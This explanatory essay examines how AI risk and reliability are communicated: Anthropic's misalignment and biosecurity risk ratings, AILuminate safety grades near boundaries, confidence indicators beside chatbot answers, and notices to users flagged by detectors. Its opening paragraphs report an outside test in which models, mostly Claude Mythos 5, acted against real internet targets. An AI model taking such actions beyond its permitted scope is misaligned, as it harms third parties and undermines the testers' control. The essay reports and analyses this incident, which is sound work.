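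The main incident came from a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report: Reading It For The Cybers* (2026), a post on a security blog, the institute ran one challenge 122 times with several models, and in ten of those runs a model acted against real targets on the internet. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts when it published the rating.

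Readers who saw only the change from "very low" to "low" would naturally conclude that Anthropic now thought catastrophe more likely. Axios' headline, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, gave that impression. The Next Web concluded nearly the opposite, that the change reflected uncertainty and not new evidence. That also goes too far, because a model attacking real targets is new evidence, even if nobody has worked out what it implies.

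Another rating in the same report, for chemical and biological weapons, also moved from "very low" to "low". Anthropic corrected its February rating after discovering that its filters against help with biological weapons had not run on contractors' conversations for eleven months. It thought it very unlikely that this gap had raised real-world risk. Someone comparing the two ratings would see the same change and could not tell that the causes differed.

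The misalignment rating is easier to understand as two statements. The wording below is a suggestion based on the explanation Anthropic gave:

> Our arguments still support a very low likelihood that our current models will cause a catastrophe through misalignment. We are less certain of this than we were in February, because a model attacked real targets during an outside test and we have not yet reviewed the transcripts. Until we do, we will take the precautions we would take if the risk were low rather than very low.

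This version still needs a number, or at least a range, for "very low". Axios and The Next Web both repeated the ratings without giving a probability for either, so their readers could not tell whether "low" meant 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000,000. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) complains more generally that AI companies do not make standardized claims about risk that others can cleanly verify or falsify. A defined range would make such claims easier to check and to compare over time. But the corresponding chapter in February was titled "Sabotage", so anyone comparing the two ratings must first check that they cover the same harms.

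Anthropic had a respectable reason for using a single cautious rating. According to Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long commentary, the company defines this risk as expected catastrophic harm, which depends on the probability of every outcome, including the possibility that its own reasoning is wrong. Suppose its arguments imply a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe, but there is a 10% chance that they are badly mistaken and the true figure is 1 in 100. The overall probability is:

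0.9 × 1/10,000 + 0.1 × 1/100 ≈ 1/900

These numbers are invented, but they show how a modest doubt about an argument can make the estimated risk eleven times higher than the argument alone implies. The estimate should include that doubt. Mowshowitz disputes several steps in Anthropic's reasoning, but says he would have rated the risk "low" even if he had accepted them all. He also points out that Anthropic rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment alone as "low", and the total risk cannot be lower than the risk from one source.

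A single rating also makes it easier to decide what to do. Someone choosing how many safeguards to install needs one answer, and it is safer to err towards too many.

The security blog objects that Anthropic raised the rating as a precaution when its formal reasoning didn't require it. This would be a weak objection if the rating were used only to choose safeguards, because safeguards are meant to be cautious. It is a stronger objection to a published series of ratings. If Anthropic reviews the transcripts and finds them reassuring, the rating may return to "very low" without any change in the models. The rating may also stay the same if the models become more dangerous while the evidence improves, and outsiders would then miss the trend. The one-word rating also leaves out disagreement. The Next Web quotes a review that Anthropic had Claude write for the report, which described the decision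 to raise the level as "genuinely contested inside the company".

Publishing two statements, followed by the level chosen for planning, would keep the benefits of caution without these drawbacks. Anthropic nearly did this elsewhere in the report. When it assessed whether its models could automate AI research, it added that it was less confident than in earlier reports because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in the models. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, made a similar distinction in its review of the February report. It judged the level of risk separately from the evidence Anthropic had offered for it.

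### Changes that a category hides

Anthropic's earlier ratings also show that a risk estimate can change while its category stays the same. In a pilot report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) called the risk from misaligned autonomous actions "very low, but not completely negligible". In April 2026 Anthropic described the risk from a newer model as very low, but higher than for previous models. Readers learned that the estimate had risen only because Anthropic included the comparison with previous models. In the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, published before the August report, Anthropic wrote that alignment risk "remains" low. A reader who compared that sentence with the August announcement might wonder how the risk could have risen to low if it was already low.

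A threshold creates a similar problem, because a model can be close to it for months before anyone agrees that the model has crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already passed the company's early-warning threshold.

When grades are based on measured rates, readers can calculate how much a boundary matters. MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, publishes safety grades for chatbots under the name AILuminate. It sends each system prompts from 12 hazard categories, and a set of AI evaluators decides which responses violate its standard. Four of the five grades depend on how the system compares with a reference system. The last column of the table is based on an assumed reference system that gives violating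 responses to 2% of prompts.

| Grade | Violating responses | If the reference rate is 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Very Good | less than half the reference rate | from 0.1% to just under 1% |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference rate | from 1% to 3% |
| Fair | more than 1.5 times the reference rate | above 3%, up to 6% |
| Poor | more than 3 times the reference rate | above 6% |

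Suppose a system gives 9 violating responses to 1,000 prompts. Its violation rate is 0.9%, so its grade is "Very Good". One more violation would have lowered the grade to "Good". The 95% Wilson confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 1.7%, and most of that range lies in the "Good" band.

Repeating the test could easily change the grade. A system with a true rate of 0.9% has about a 41% chance of producing 10 or more violations in 1,000 prompts and receiving "Good". A slightly worse system, with a true rate of 1.1%, has about a one-in-three chance of receiving "Very Good". Two companies with nearly identical products could therefore get different grades, and the slightly worse product could get the better one. The company with the better grade would probably advertise it.

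Larger tests help, but only to a limited extent. MLCommons uses 12,000 private prompts per language for its official test. At that size, a rate of 0.9% has an interval from about 0.75% to 1.09%, which still crosses the 1% boundary. Testers would need roughly 38,000 prompts to bring the upper limit down to 1%, and even more if many of the prompts are variations on the same request.

The boundary is also uncertain, because testers estimate the reference rate from a sample. If the reference system gives 20 violating responses to 1,000 prompts, the interval for its rate runs from about 1.3% to 3.1%. The first system's rate is 0.45 times the reference rate, but the interval for that ratio runs from about 0.2 to 1.0 if the two samples are independent. Giving both systems the same prompts and comparing them prompt by prompt would probably narrow that interval.

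Systems with the same grade can have very different violation rates. If the reference rate is 2%, systems that violate on 0.15% and 0.95% of prompts are both graded "Very Good", although the second does so six times as often. A system at 1.05% gets a different grade from one at 0.95%, even though their rates are close.

### Relative and absolute cut-offs

Comparing a system with a reference can make the result depend less on how difficult the prompts were. Testers can make any chatbot look bad by writing harder prompts, so a rate of 2% on a difficult test may be better than 1% on an easy one. If harder prompts affect the reference system in the same way, the ratio between the two rates stays about the same. A purchaser choosing among today's products can then use the ratio without knowing the difficulty of the prompts.

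The ratio is much less useful to someone who wants to know how often a system fails. A "Good" system may give up to 30 violating responses in 1,000 if the reference violates on 2% of prompts, and up to 300 if the reference violates on 20%. A parent may well take "Good" to mean "safe enough for my child", when it means "about as safe as the reference". Even a "Fair" system can produce nearly three times as many violations as the reference.

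Relative grades also change when the reference does. If MLCommons replaced a reference that violates on 2% of prompts with one that violates on 1%, an unchanged system at 0.9% would fall from "Very Good" to "Good". Its users might think an update had made it worse. A published grade therefore needs to appear with the benchmark version and the reference's name or violation rate.

An absolute cut-off, such as the 0.1% for "Excellent", avoids these problems. It means the same thing from year to year as long as the prompts and evaluators stay the same, and it sets a goal that doesn't depend on how well other companies are doing. But a low cut-off requires a large test. With 12,000 prompts, the upper end of a system's 95% interval stays below 0.1% only if the system has five or fewer violations.

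If evaluators wrongly mark 1 in 1,000 safe responses as unsafe, a faultless system will miss the absolute cut-off for "Excellent". With relative grades, these false alarms make systems look more alike. Suppose the true rates of unsafe responses are 0.5% for a system and 2% for the reference, a ratio of one quarter, and the evaluators wrongly mark 1% of safe responses. The measured rates will be about 1.5% and 3%, a ratio of about one half. This puts the system on the boundary between "Very Good" and "Good", although its true ratio is well within "Very Good".

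Combining relative and absolute rules causes problems as systems improve. When the reference rate falls to 0.2%, half of it is 0.1%, and the "Very Good" band disappears. A system could then move straight from "Good" to "Excellent" by avoiding one more violation in several thousand prompts.

Absolute cut-offs also become outdated, as happened with European energy labels. Manufacturers improved their appliances so much that the European Union had to add A+, A++ and A+++ above the original top class. In 2021 it began returning labels to a plain A-to-G scale with stricter requirements, so a refrigerator could drop several classes without using any more electricity. AI benchmarks will probably need revising much sooner because models change so quickly. Publishing both the old and new grades for a time would keep readers from mistaking the revision for a change in the product.

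None of these grades covers everything a user might mean by "safe". MLCommons says AILuminate tests only single prompts and responses and leaves out hazards that develop over a longer exchange. An assistant graded "Excellent" could still gradually confirm a user's delusion over 200 messages.

### When people act on a grade

Small differences at a boundary can matter because people respond to grades, and there is good evidence of this from another field. The review site Yelp showed restaurants' average scores rounded to the nearest half star, so a restaurant averaging 3.24 had three stars and one averaging 3.26 had three and a half. In a 2012 study, the economists Michael Anderson and Jeremy Magruder compared restaurants just above and just below such boundaries. An extra half star made restaurants sell out 19 percentage points more often, even though their underlying scores were almost equal.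 The effect was larger where diners had less other information about the restaurant.

Most buyers of AI products have very little independent information about how often a system flatters or misleads people, and restaurant stars had the most influence when diners were in a similar position. The comparison is limited, because choosing an AI assistant is not much like choosing dinner, and a person can leave a chatbot more easily than a restaurant table. Developers also have a reason to aim for a rate just good enough to earn the next grade. A company with a violation rate of 1.05% gains a better grade by removing a handful of violations, while one at 2.5% could halve its rate and keep the same grade.

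Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews media for families, rated the versions of Google's Gemini for children and teenagers "high risk" in September 2025. A parent can't tell from the words "high risk" alone whether harmful answers are common, whether they are rare but severe, or whether the reviewers were being cautious about something they couldn't measure. A parent might forbid a product that often gives harmful advice, but sit beside a child who uses one that nobody has tested properly. A useful rating would come with a sentence on what went wrong and how often, and another on how thoroughly the reviewers tested the product.

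When a result falls near a grade boundary, a tester can grade by the upper end of the interval, which protects users from lucky results but is strict. On a test of 1,000 prompts, a system could have at most three violations and still be graded "Very Good" under the 1% cut-off. This rule also rewards companies that can afford bigger tests. Grading by the best estimate is fairer between companies on average, but it produces more grades that are too generous. For a safety grade that parents or schools rely on, the stricter rule is easier to defend, provided the tester gives every system the same number of prompts.

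Whichever rule the tester chooses, the rate and the cut-off should appear beside the grade:

> This assistant's grade is **Very Good, but close to Good**. It gave violating responses to 9 of 1,000 test prompts (0.9%), and the limit for Very Good is 1%. Because the choice of prompts involved chance, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.7%.

A later test might find 11 violations in 1,000 prompts. The grade would fall to "Good", but chance could easily produce a difference of two violations, so a headline about declining safety would be wrong. The tester can avoid prompting such a headline by reporting each new rate but changing the published grade only when the new result differs from the old one by more than chance would explain.

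## Showing confidence beside an AI answer

A grade describes a whole product, but someone deciding whether to act on an answer needs to know how reliable that answer is. Developers and researchers have tried several kinds of indicator:

- a percentage, such as "85% confident";
- a label, such as "high confidence" or "low confidence";
- hedged wording in the answer itself, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems...";
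- highlighting on the words or sentences most likely to be wrong;
- links to sources, which help users check an answer but don't tell them how likely it is to be right.

Researchers have tested all of these on AI answers, so the conclusions rely less on evidence from other fields. But as in the health experiments, participants usually had nothing at stake.

### What people take "85% confident" to mean

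*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) combined interviews with eight people, a survey of 1,000 and an experiment with 5,151. All the participants lived in the United States and already used AI. Four of the six authors worked at Meta, which runs a chatbot and has a commercial interest in what makes users trust one.

The interviewees looked at mock-ups of a chatbot answering a question about a drug's side effects, with indicators such as "85%" or "low confidence". They all wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they understood the percentage differently. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was right or that came from the cited source. One thought that high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to.

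Readers can interpret "85% confident" beside an AI answer in different ways, which lead to different behaviour. If it means the answer has an 85% chance of being right, the whole answer may be wrong, so an important answer needs checking. A reader who thinks it means 85% of the answer is right may expect sound advice with a few mistakes. A reader who thinks it means the system has already checked the answer has no reason to check it again.

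Several interviewees switched between meanings during the conversation. They disagreed about what the percentage counted, whereas readers of a word such as "likely" disagree about which number it stands for. Interviews with eight people aged 16 to 29 can't show how common each interpretation is, but they do show that a bare percentage can give a reader a false sense of safety.

In the survey, 79% of respondents said it was important to know when a chatbot wasn't confident about health advice, compared with 42% for role-play and games. About 95% checked AI answers at least some of the time, mostly by searching online or reading the sources. Few asked the chatbot for a confidence rating, but respondents might still use one that appeared automatically, which the survey didn't cover.

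### How much indicators change first impressions

Each participant in the experiment saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about caring for a snake plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer was right or wrong. The wrong plant answer, for example, recommended watering every day. Some screenshots had no indicator. The others had a label, a more prominent label in a speech bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), source icons, or source icons with confident or doubtful wording. Participants rated the chatbot, learned whether its answer was right, and then rated the chatbot again.

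Participants rated answers with high-confidence indicators only slightly more accurate than answers with low-confidence indicators, at an average of 3.77 versus 3.62 on a five-point scale. In the same analysis, right answers also averaged 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62, so the indicator influenced ratings about as much as whether the answer was right. Even answers with low-confidence indicators averaged above the middle of the scale.

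Initial trust was slightly higher with labels than with percentages, although most interviewees had said they preferred percentages because they seemed more exact. Source icons also did slightly better than percentages. But none of the indicators detectably changed trust compared with showing no indicator.

The differences between indicators disappeared once participants knew whether the answer was right. Trust rose by about 0.5 points on average after a right answer and fell by 1.4 after a wrong one. Confident errors reduced trust more than hesitant ones, and Warren and colleagues suggest that developers may do better to show too little confidence than too much. This advice is debatable, because trust probably fell further after confident errors partly because it had started higher. Also, if an assistant often labels correct answers "low confidence", users may learn to ignore the warning.

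Participants were more sceptical of the medical answers whichever indicator they saw. The researchers also suggest that confidence indicators had less effect on medical topics, but they found no significant difference in that effect when they analysed perceived accuracy.

The main limitation is that the experiment measured perceptions rather than decisions. Participants saw a single screenshot and had no reason to open a source or act on the advice. Someone about to take a drug might pay more attention to a warning.

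### Accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones

A confidence indicator is useful if it helps people accept right answers and reject wrong ones more often, which researchers call appropriate reliance. Measuring this requires separate acceptance rates for right and wrong answers, because an indicator that raises or lowers trust may only make people believe more errors or reject more good answers.

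The table shows the difference with invented figures for 100 answers, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong.

| Indicator | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Good decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72 of 80 (90%) | 16 of 20 (80%) | 76 |
| Hedge that lowers both rates equally | 52 of 80 (65%) | 11 of 20 (55%) | 61 |
| Hedge that mostly affects wrong answers | 68 of 80 (85%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 80 |

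The first hedge lowers each acceptance rate by 25 percentage points and leaves people making worse decisions, because it prevents five mistakes but makes them reject 20 good answers. This is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer does more than four times as much harm as rejecting a right one, which may be true of drug doses but probably not of film recommendations. A survey about trust might still find that both hedges "reduce overreliance", because both make people accept fewer answers overall.

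In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) measured decisions directly by asking 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants also saw answers from an invented AI search engine, which was right on four of the eight. In two groups, half of the answers began with a hedge, either first-person ("I'm not sure, but...") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but..."). The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge gave no clue about whether an answer was wrong.

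People who saw first-person hedges answered 73% of the questions correctly, compared with 64% of those who saw no hedges. Impersonal hedges had a smaller effect that could be due to chance. In an exploratory analysis that separated right from wrong AI answers, first-person hedges reduced acceptance of right answers from 92% to 89% and of wrong answers from 56% to 48%. Impersonal hedges reduced acceptance of right answers from 95% to 83% and of wrong answers from 67% to 52%, which is closer to the equal reduction in the table.

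The random hedges probably helped because they prompted people to check. Participants reported doing their own web search for 34% of answers with a first-person hedge and 23% of those without one, and a search can expose an error that the hedge doesn't reveal. These participants were almost as accurate on answers without a hedge (74%) as on answers with one (76%), so the hedges may have made them more careful with all the answers.

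First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system again, even though they had made better decisions with it. A company that judged wording by users' trust would have rejected the wording that helped them most. But Kim and colleagues tested a search engine that was wrong half the time, so caution helped more than it usually would. People who saw no AI answers did as well as those who saw first-person hedges, with 74% correct.

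### Aiming the warning

A hedge can help more if it appears mainly on wrong answers. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) showed 210 people recorded exchanges in which a person told an AI model which puzzle piece to place. The model had chosen the right piece about 36% of the time. Participants decided whether they would accept each move, usually without seeing the board.

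| What participants saw | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79% | 78% |
| The message and a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| The description, with hedges only on wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| The description, with hedges based on the model's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% |
| The original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

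Participants accepted right and wrong moves equally often when they had only the original message. A clear description of what the AI had done helped them catch errors, even with no statement of confidence. Adding hedges to about half of the wrong moves helped further, but a developer can't copy this method because it requires knowing which moves are wrong.

The hedges that a developer could use in practice, based on the model's own uncertainty, seemed to put people off right moves more than wrong ones. The difference from the description alone could be due to chance, but there was no sign of a benefit. About 69% of the moves with these hedges were wrong, compared with about 64% of all moves, so participants could learn very little from them.

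A confidence score can be right on average and still be useless for deciding which answers to check. In a larger set of moves, GPT-4.1 chose the right piece 53% of the time, while the probabilities it assigned to its choices averaged 97%. When the researchers asked it separately how likely each piece was to be the intended one, its average confidence in its choice was 55%. This second score was much better calibrated, meaning its probabilities came closer to how often the model was right. But a score of 53% on every move would also be well calibrated, and it wouldn't help a reader tell the right choices from the wrong ones.

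An indicator also has to discriminate, by giving higher scores to right answers than to wrong ones. On the moves used in the human experiment, GPT-4.1's second score did this no better than chance. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) summarizes earlier research in which confidence scores brought people's trust closer to the system's accuracy but didn't improve their decisions, because people couldn't tell right from wrong among answers with similar scores.

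### Marking the doubtful part of an answer

A long answer may contain one doubtful claim among many sound ones. Results so far are mixed on whether highlighting that claim helps people check it. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) asked 192 people, nearly all with degrees, eight difficult medical questions and gave them answers from an AI that was right on half of the questions.

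One group saw no indicator, and another saw a bar with a single uncertainty score for the whole answer. The relation-level group saw a diagram that split the answer into a main claim and the arguments for and against it, with a score for each. The word-level group saw red shading on the words where the model's uncertainty was highest.

| Uncertainty shown | Agreed with the AI when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Participants' own accuracy |
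|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 52% | 66% |
| Whole answer | 77% | 55% | 62% |
| Each relation | 82% | 52% | 65% |
| Each word | 89% | 57% | 65% |

Word-level marks raised participants' agreement with both right and wrong answers by about six percentage points, which is as unhelpful as a blanket hedge that lowers agreement with both. None of the indicators made participants significantly more accurate.

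The relation-level diagram barely changed agreement but reduced outside checking. Participants who saw it clicked a source link on 32% of questions, compared with 56% without an indicator, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the diagram instead of checking elsewhere. If so, a detailed display of doubt can reduce checking in the same way as believing that the system has already checked its answer.

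The experiment can't show that the level of detail caused these differences, because the kind of display and the way the scores were calculated also varied between groups. The scores may also have been unreliable, since nobody had adjusted them to match the model's accuracy. Warren and colleagues cite another experiment in which highlighting uncertain passages made people rely less on wrong answers but also reject more right ones.

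Highlights may work better when they come with a reason and a suggested next step. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared two displays with 18 participants, who had only five chances to check facts in a long answer. One display labelled every sentence as having low, medium or high support. The other, also called U-Lens, listed specific details to check, explained why each might be wrong and suggested what to do next, such as a web search.

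With the labels, participants used an average of 1.75 of their five checks on text that contained no error, compared with 0.13 with U-Lens. They also finished faster with U-Lens, in 22 minutes instead of 29. They judged 73% of the checked items correctly with U-Lens and 63% with labels, but the study was so small that this difference could be due to chance. Six participants worried that jumping between marked details had fragmented their reading or drawn their attention away from everything else. If so, they could more easily miss an unmarked error.

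### Wording that explains the number

A confidence score is easier to interpret alongside the AI's record on similar cases. *Communicating Uncertainty in Explanations of the Outcomes of Machine Learning Models* (Zukerman and Maruf, 2024) tested this with 86 people, who read an AI's predictions about whether retirement village residents were at risk of heart disease. A short version said the AI was, for example, "90% confident", and a longer one added that the AI had been right about 180 of 200 similar residents.

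When people saw both versions and were asked which would help them make a better decision, they chose the longer one 90 times and the short one 10 times. But separate groups who each saw only one version were about equally willing to accept the predictions. Acceptance depended more on the percentage shown, rising at 90% and falling at 65%. Zukerman and Maruf had invented the percentages and did not measure whether people accepted right predictions more often than wrong ones. There is therefore good reason to use the longer wording as an explanation, but nobody has shown that it improves decisions.

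The number of past cases is also worth including. Among people who saw only the longer version, a record of 200 cases raised acceptance and a record of 20 lowered it. This is sensible, because 180 out of 200 has a 95% interval of about 85–93%, while 18 out of 20 has one of about 70–97%. The effect was not clear among people who saw both versions.

To produce such a record, a developer can group past answers by topic and confidence score, have people check a random sample from each group, and count how many were right. The topic matters because a good record on recipes says little about drug doses. If the share of right answers hardly changes from low scores to high ones, the score doesn't discriminate, and the developer should leave it out and make the answer easier to check instead. If it does discriminate, the notice might read:

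> **This answer may be wrong.** We checked 200 of this assistant's answers about medicines that had a similar confidence score. Of these, 130 were completely right and 70 contained at least one error. Nobody has checked this answer. Before taking the medicine, compare the dose with the leaflet in the packet.

"Completely right" and "at least one error" should keep readers from taking the figure as the share of each answer that is right. The statement that nobody has checked this answer addresses the most dangerous misunderstanding, and the last sentence tells the reader where to look. Nobody has tested this wording, and it is too long to appear beside every answer on a phone. A shorter version could link to the full one:

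> When we checked 200 answers like this one, 65% were completely right. Nobody has checked this one.

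## Telling a person that their own conversation was flagged

A developer may also want to contact a user after a conversation has ended because a detector flagged it for AI behaviour such as confirming a delusion. The user did not ask for this check, may have enjoyed the conversation and cannot see how the detector works. Doctors have long experience giving people similar news. A positive screening test is alarming, but it only means that a person needs a closer look, and many people who test positive turn out to be healthy.

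### How many flags are real

Take a behaviour that occurs in 1 in 1,300 conversations, the rate that Sharma and colleagues estimated for severe reality distortion potential, and an imaginary detector with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity. In 1,000,000 conversations:

- about 769 show the behaviour, and the detector flags 692 of them;
- about 999,231 do not show it, and the detector flags about 9,990 of these by mistake.

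Only 692 of the roughly 10,700 flags are correct. If the developer told every flagged user that the assistant had "probably" distorted their beliefs, the developer would be wrong about 14 times out of 15.

This surprises people because 99% specificity sounds like a 99% chance that a flag is right. But specificity describes only the harmless conversations, and there are 1,299 of those for every real case. The general formula is:

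predictive value = (base rate × sensitivity) ÷ [base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × (1 − specificity)]

The predictive value depends heavily on the base rate. It rises to about 65% if the developer runs the same detector on conversations where the behaviour occurs 1 time in 50, and falls below 1% if the behaviour occurs 1 time in 10,000. A flag on a long conversation about a neighbour's supposed plot may therefore deserve more weight than the same flag on a request for a spreadsheet formula.

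Small differences in specificity matter just as much. At a specificity of 99.99%, about 87% of the severe ratings in the Claude.ai study would be right, but at 99.95%, only about 34% would be. Without knowing which figure is closer to the true specificity, nobody could have told the affected users how much to worry.

### What a second check adds

A developer can run a second check on the flagged conversations before contacting anyone. The figures in the table are for a second check that has the same sensitivity and specificity as the first and catches real cases independently of it. In the last two rows, the second check repeats some of the first check's false alarms.

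| Conversations remaining, out of 1,000,000 | Real cases | Harmless | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one check | 692 | about 9,990 | 6–7% |
| After two checks with independent errors | 623 | about 100 | 86% |
| If the second repeats a tenth of the false alarms | 623 | about 1,000 | 38% |
| If the second repeats half of the false alarms | 623 | about 5,000 | 11% |

An independent second check makes a flag far more believable but leads to 69 more missed cases. Two detectors built on similar AI models may well make the same mistakes, such as taking a novelist's dialogue for a real delusion. The developer should therefore measure the second check's errors on conversations the first has already flagged, instead of multiplying their separate error rates.

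A second check helps only if it provides new information about the particular problem. For example, Du, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Prenatal diagnostic outcomes and positive predictive values in 1,326 pregnancies*, followed up women at a Chinese hospital whose blood tests had suggested a chromosome disorder in the fetus. For trisomy 18, a severe disorder, the blood test was right in 15% of cases with a normal ultrasound and in every case with three or more minor ultrasound signs. Ultrasound was much less informative about sex chromosome disorders, for which the blood test was right in 49% of cases with a normal ultrasound, 43% with one minor sign and 35% with two.

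The strength of the first result can also help show how likely it is to be right. Positive tests for Down syndrome were right 25% of the time when the score had barely passed the cut-off, and at least 95% of the time when it was four times the cut-off or higher. An AI developer could likewise work out how often weak and strong flags are each right.

### Helping people see why most flags are wrong

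Few people can work out a predictive value from percentages. In *Improving patient understanding of prenatal screening tests*, West and Brase (2023) gave realistic figures for a prenatal screening test to 399 students, and then to 429 adults recruited online. Each participant read about one of three rare conditions, with the figures given as either percentages or natural frequencies, and saw a diagram. They had to work out how many women would test positive and how many of those results would be correct. For DiGeorge syndrome, 3 out of 43 positive results would be correct, which is about the same predictive value as the imaginary AI detector's.

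At most 1.5% of any group answered correctly when given percentages, compared with 27–29% of the students and 37–40% of the online adults when given natural frequencies. The gap may exaggerate the benefit of natural frequencies, because everyone had to answer in counts, so those who saw percentages had to convert them first.

Participants rated usefulness similarly whichever format they saw, mostly around 60 out of 100. West and Brase conclude that people do not notice how much the format helps them. However, participants were rating how useful the test was for expectant parents, not how clear the figures were. The ratings may instead mean that seeing how few positive results were correct did not lower people's opinion of the test. That would be more worrying for anyone who hopes that clear figures will prevent overreaction.

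Other experiments have found the same advantage for natural frequencies. McDowell and Jacobs (2016), in *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?*, analysed 90 effects from 30 papers. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) reports that in McDowell and Jacobs's full meta-analysis, published in 2017, the average share of correct answers rose from 4% with probabilities to 24% with natural frequencies. About three-quarters of people still answered incorrectly. Weber and colleagues found that many participants turned the counts back into probabilities, perhaps because school had taught them to solve such problems that way, and then struggled to find the answer.

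People do better still with a tree diagram that splits the group into real and harmless cases, and then splits each of those into flagged and unflagged ones. In *Natural frequency trees improve diagnostic efficiency in Bayesian reasoning*, 42% of answers were correct with natural frequencies in text and 60% with a tree. But even with the tree, the median time per problem was almost three minutes, and few people will study a message on their phone for that long.

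A notice should therefore do the calculation for its readers and state how often such flags are correct. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes* mentions this option for medical tests, and a notice about an AI flag could read "about 6 in 100 flags like this one are correct". The full counts can go on a linked page for readers who wonder how a "99% specific" detector can be wrong so often.

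Even a reader who understands the number may not act on it. In *Too Worried to Judge*, Colomé, Rodríguez-Ferreiro and Tubau (2018) asked 143 psychology students whether they would recommend a mammogram to a friend, or a low-salt diet against high blood pressure. The students rated cancer as less probable than high blood pressure but recommended the mammogram more strongly. Their recommendations about cancer depended on how severe and worrying they found it, while those about blood pressure also depended on how probable they thought it was. The comparison is imperfect, since a mammogram takes minutes and a diet lasts for years. Still, a phrase such as "severe reality distortion" in a notice could easily frighten people into overlooking the number beside it.

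### Prenatal blood tests: screening results that people took for diagnoses

Since the 2010s, many pregnant women have had a blood test that examines fragments of fetal DNA. The FDA, the American regulator of medical products, warned in *Genetic Non-Invasive Prenatal Screening Tests May Have False Results* (2022) that patients and doctors were treating the test's results as diagnoses. Some people had ended pregnancies based on the screening result alone. Laboratories had advertised the tests as "reliable" and "highly accurate".

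In the studies that the FDA reviewed, more than 99.9% of the tests' negative results were correct. About 90% of positive results were correct for Down syndrome, but only 2–30% for disorders caused by a small missing piece of a chromosome. Du and colleagues found similar variation at their hospital, where 79% of positive results were correct for Down syndrome, 56% for trisomy 18 and 11% for trisomy 13. Overall, 49% of positive results were correct, but quoting that figure would have misled nearly everyone who received one, because accuracy depended so much on the disorder.

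If an AI detector looks for flattery, false beliefs and bad medical advice, the developer likewise needs to calculate a separate predictive value for each, using its own users' conversations. For DiGeorge syndrome, the FDA gives a predictive value of about 30%, while the figures West and Brase took from published sources imply 7%.

The first message matters because people start worrying as soon as they receive it. *Women's experiences of counselling in cases of a screen-positive prenatal screening result* (Vuorenlehto, Hinnelä et al., 2021) surveyed 143 women in Helsinki who had a positive result from an older kind of screening. A midwife or doctor had given them the news, often by telephone. Only 44% found this first explanation clear, compared with 88% for the later one at a specialist unit. Between the two, 75% were worried or very worried, and about half expected to worry even if the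 diagnostic tests turned out normal. A developer that sends a short alert and promises details later would likewise leave people worrying without a clear explanation.

### Uncertain genetic variants: findings that people turn into answers

Genetic tests often find a "variant of uncertain significance", which nobody can yet classify as harmful or harmless. Its probability of causing disease can be anywhere from 10% to 90%. Chen, Facio and colleagues (2023), in *Rates and Classification of Variants of Uncertain Significance*, examined results from 1.69 million people and found at least one such variant in 41% of them. Testing more genes left more people with only uncertain results, while the share who received a diagnosis stayed below 20%. A developer that adds more behaviours to its detector may likewise find that doubtful flags increase faster than useful ones.

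An uncertain genetic variant should not change a patient's treatment, but some patients act on it anyway. *Communication about genetic testing with breast and ovarian cancer patients*, a review, describes a study of 17 patients with an uncertain variant. Most recalled that the result was uninformative, yet 77% interpreted it as harmful, and half of those had surgery to reduce their risk of cancer within a year. The study can't show how often this happens, since it had few patients and some may have chosen surgery anyway because of their family history. But it does show that people can remember that a result was uninformative and still believe it was bad news.

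Other people wrongly take an uncertain result as reassurance. In *Consumer Experiences and Perceptions of Genetic Counseling in Provider‐Mediated Genetic Testing*, many people with uncertain or negative results thought they didn't need counselling, though some had a family history that put them at risk whatever the test found. Telling users "We could not tell whether this conversation was harmful" could alarm one and reassure another without informing either.

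Geneticists have responded by reporting fewer of these findings. *Points to consider for the reporting of variants of uncertain significance* (Mighton, Abu-El-Haija and colleagues, 2026) recommends reporting an uncertain variant when a patient's symptoms prompted the test and the variant could explain them. It generally advises against reporting one when screening healthy people, because the variant is then much less likely to matter. Patients and their representatives, who made up only 36 of the 828 people surveyed, tended to favour reporting in more situations than professionals did.

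The distinction applies well to AI. Routine monitoring resembles screening healthy people, so a developer should not tell users about doubtful flags. A user who writes in to ask whether an assistant has misled them is more like a patient with symptoms. Such users are probably more likely to have been misled, they have asked for an answer, and even an uncertain one may help them decide what to check.

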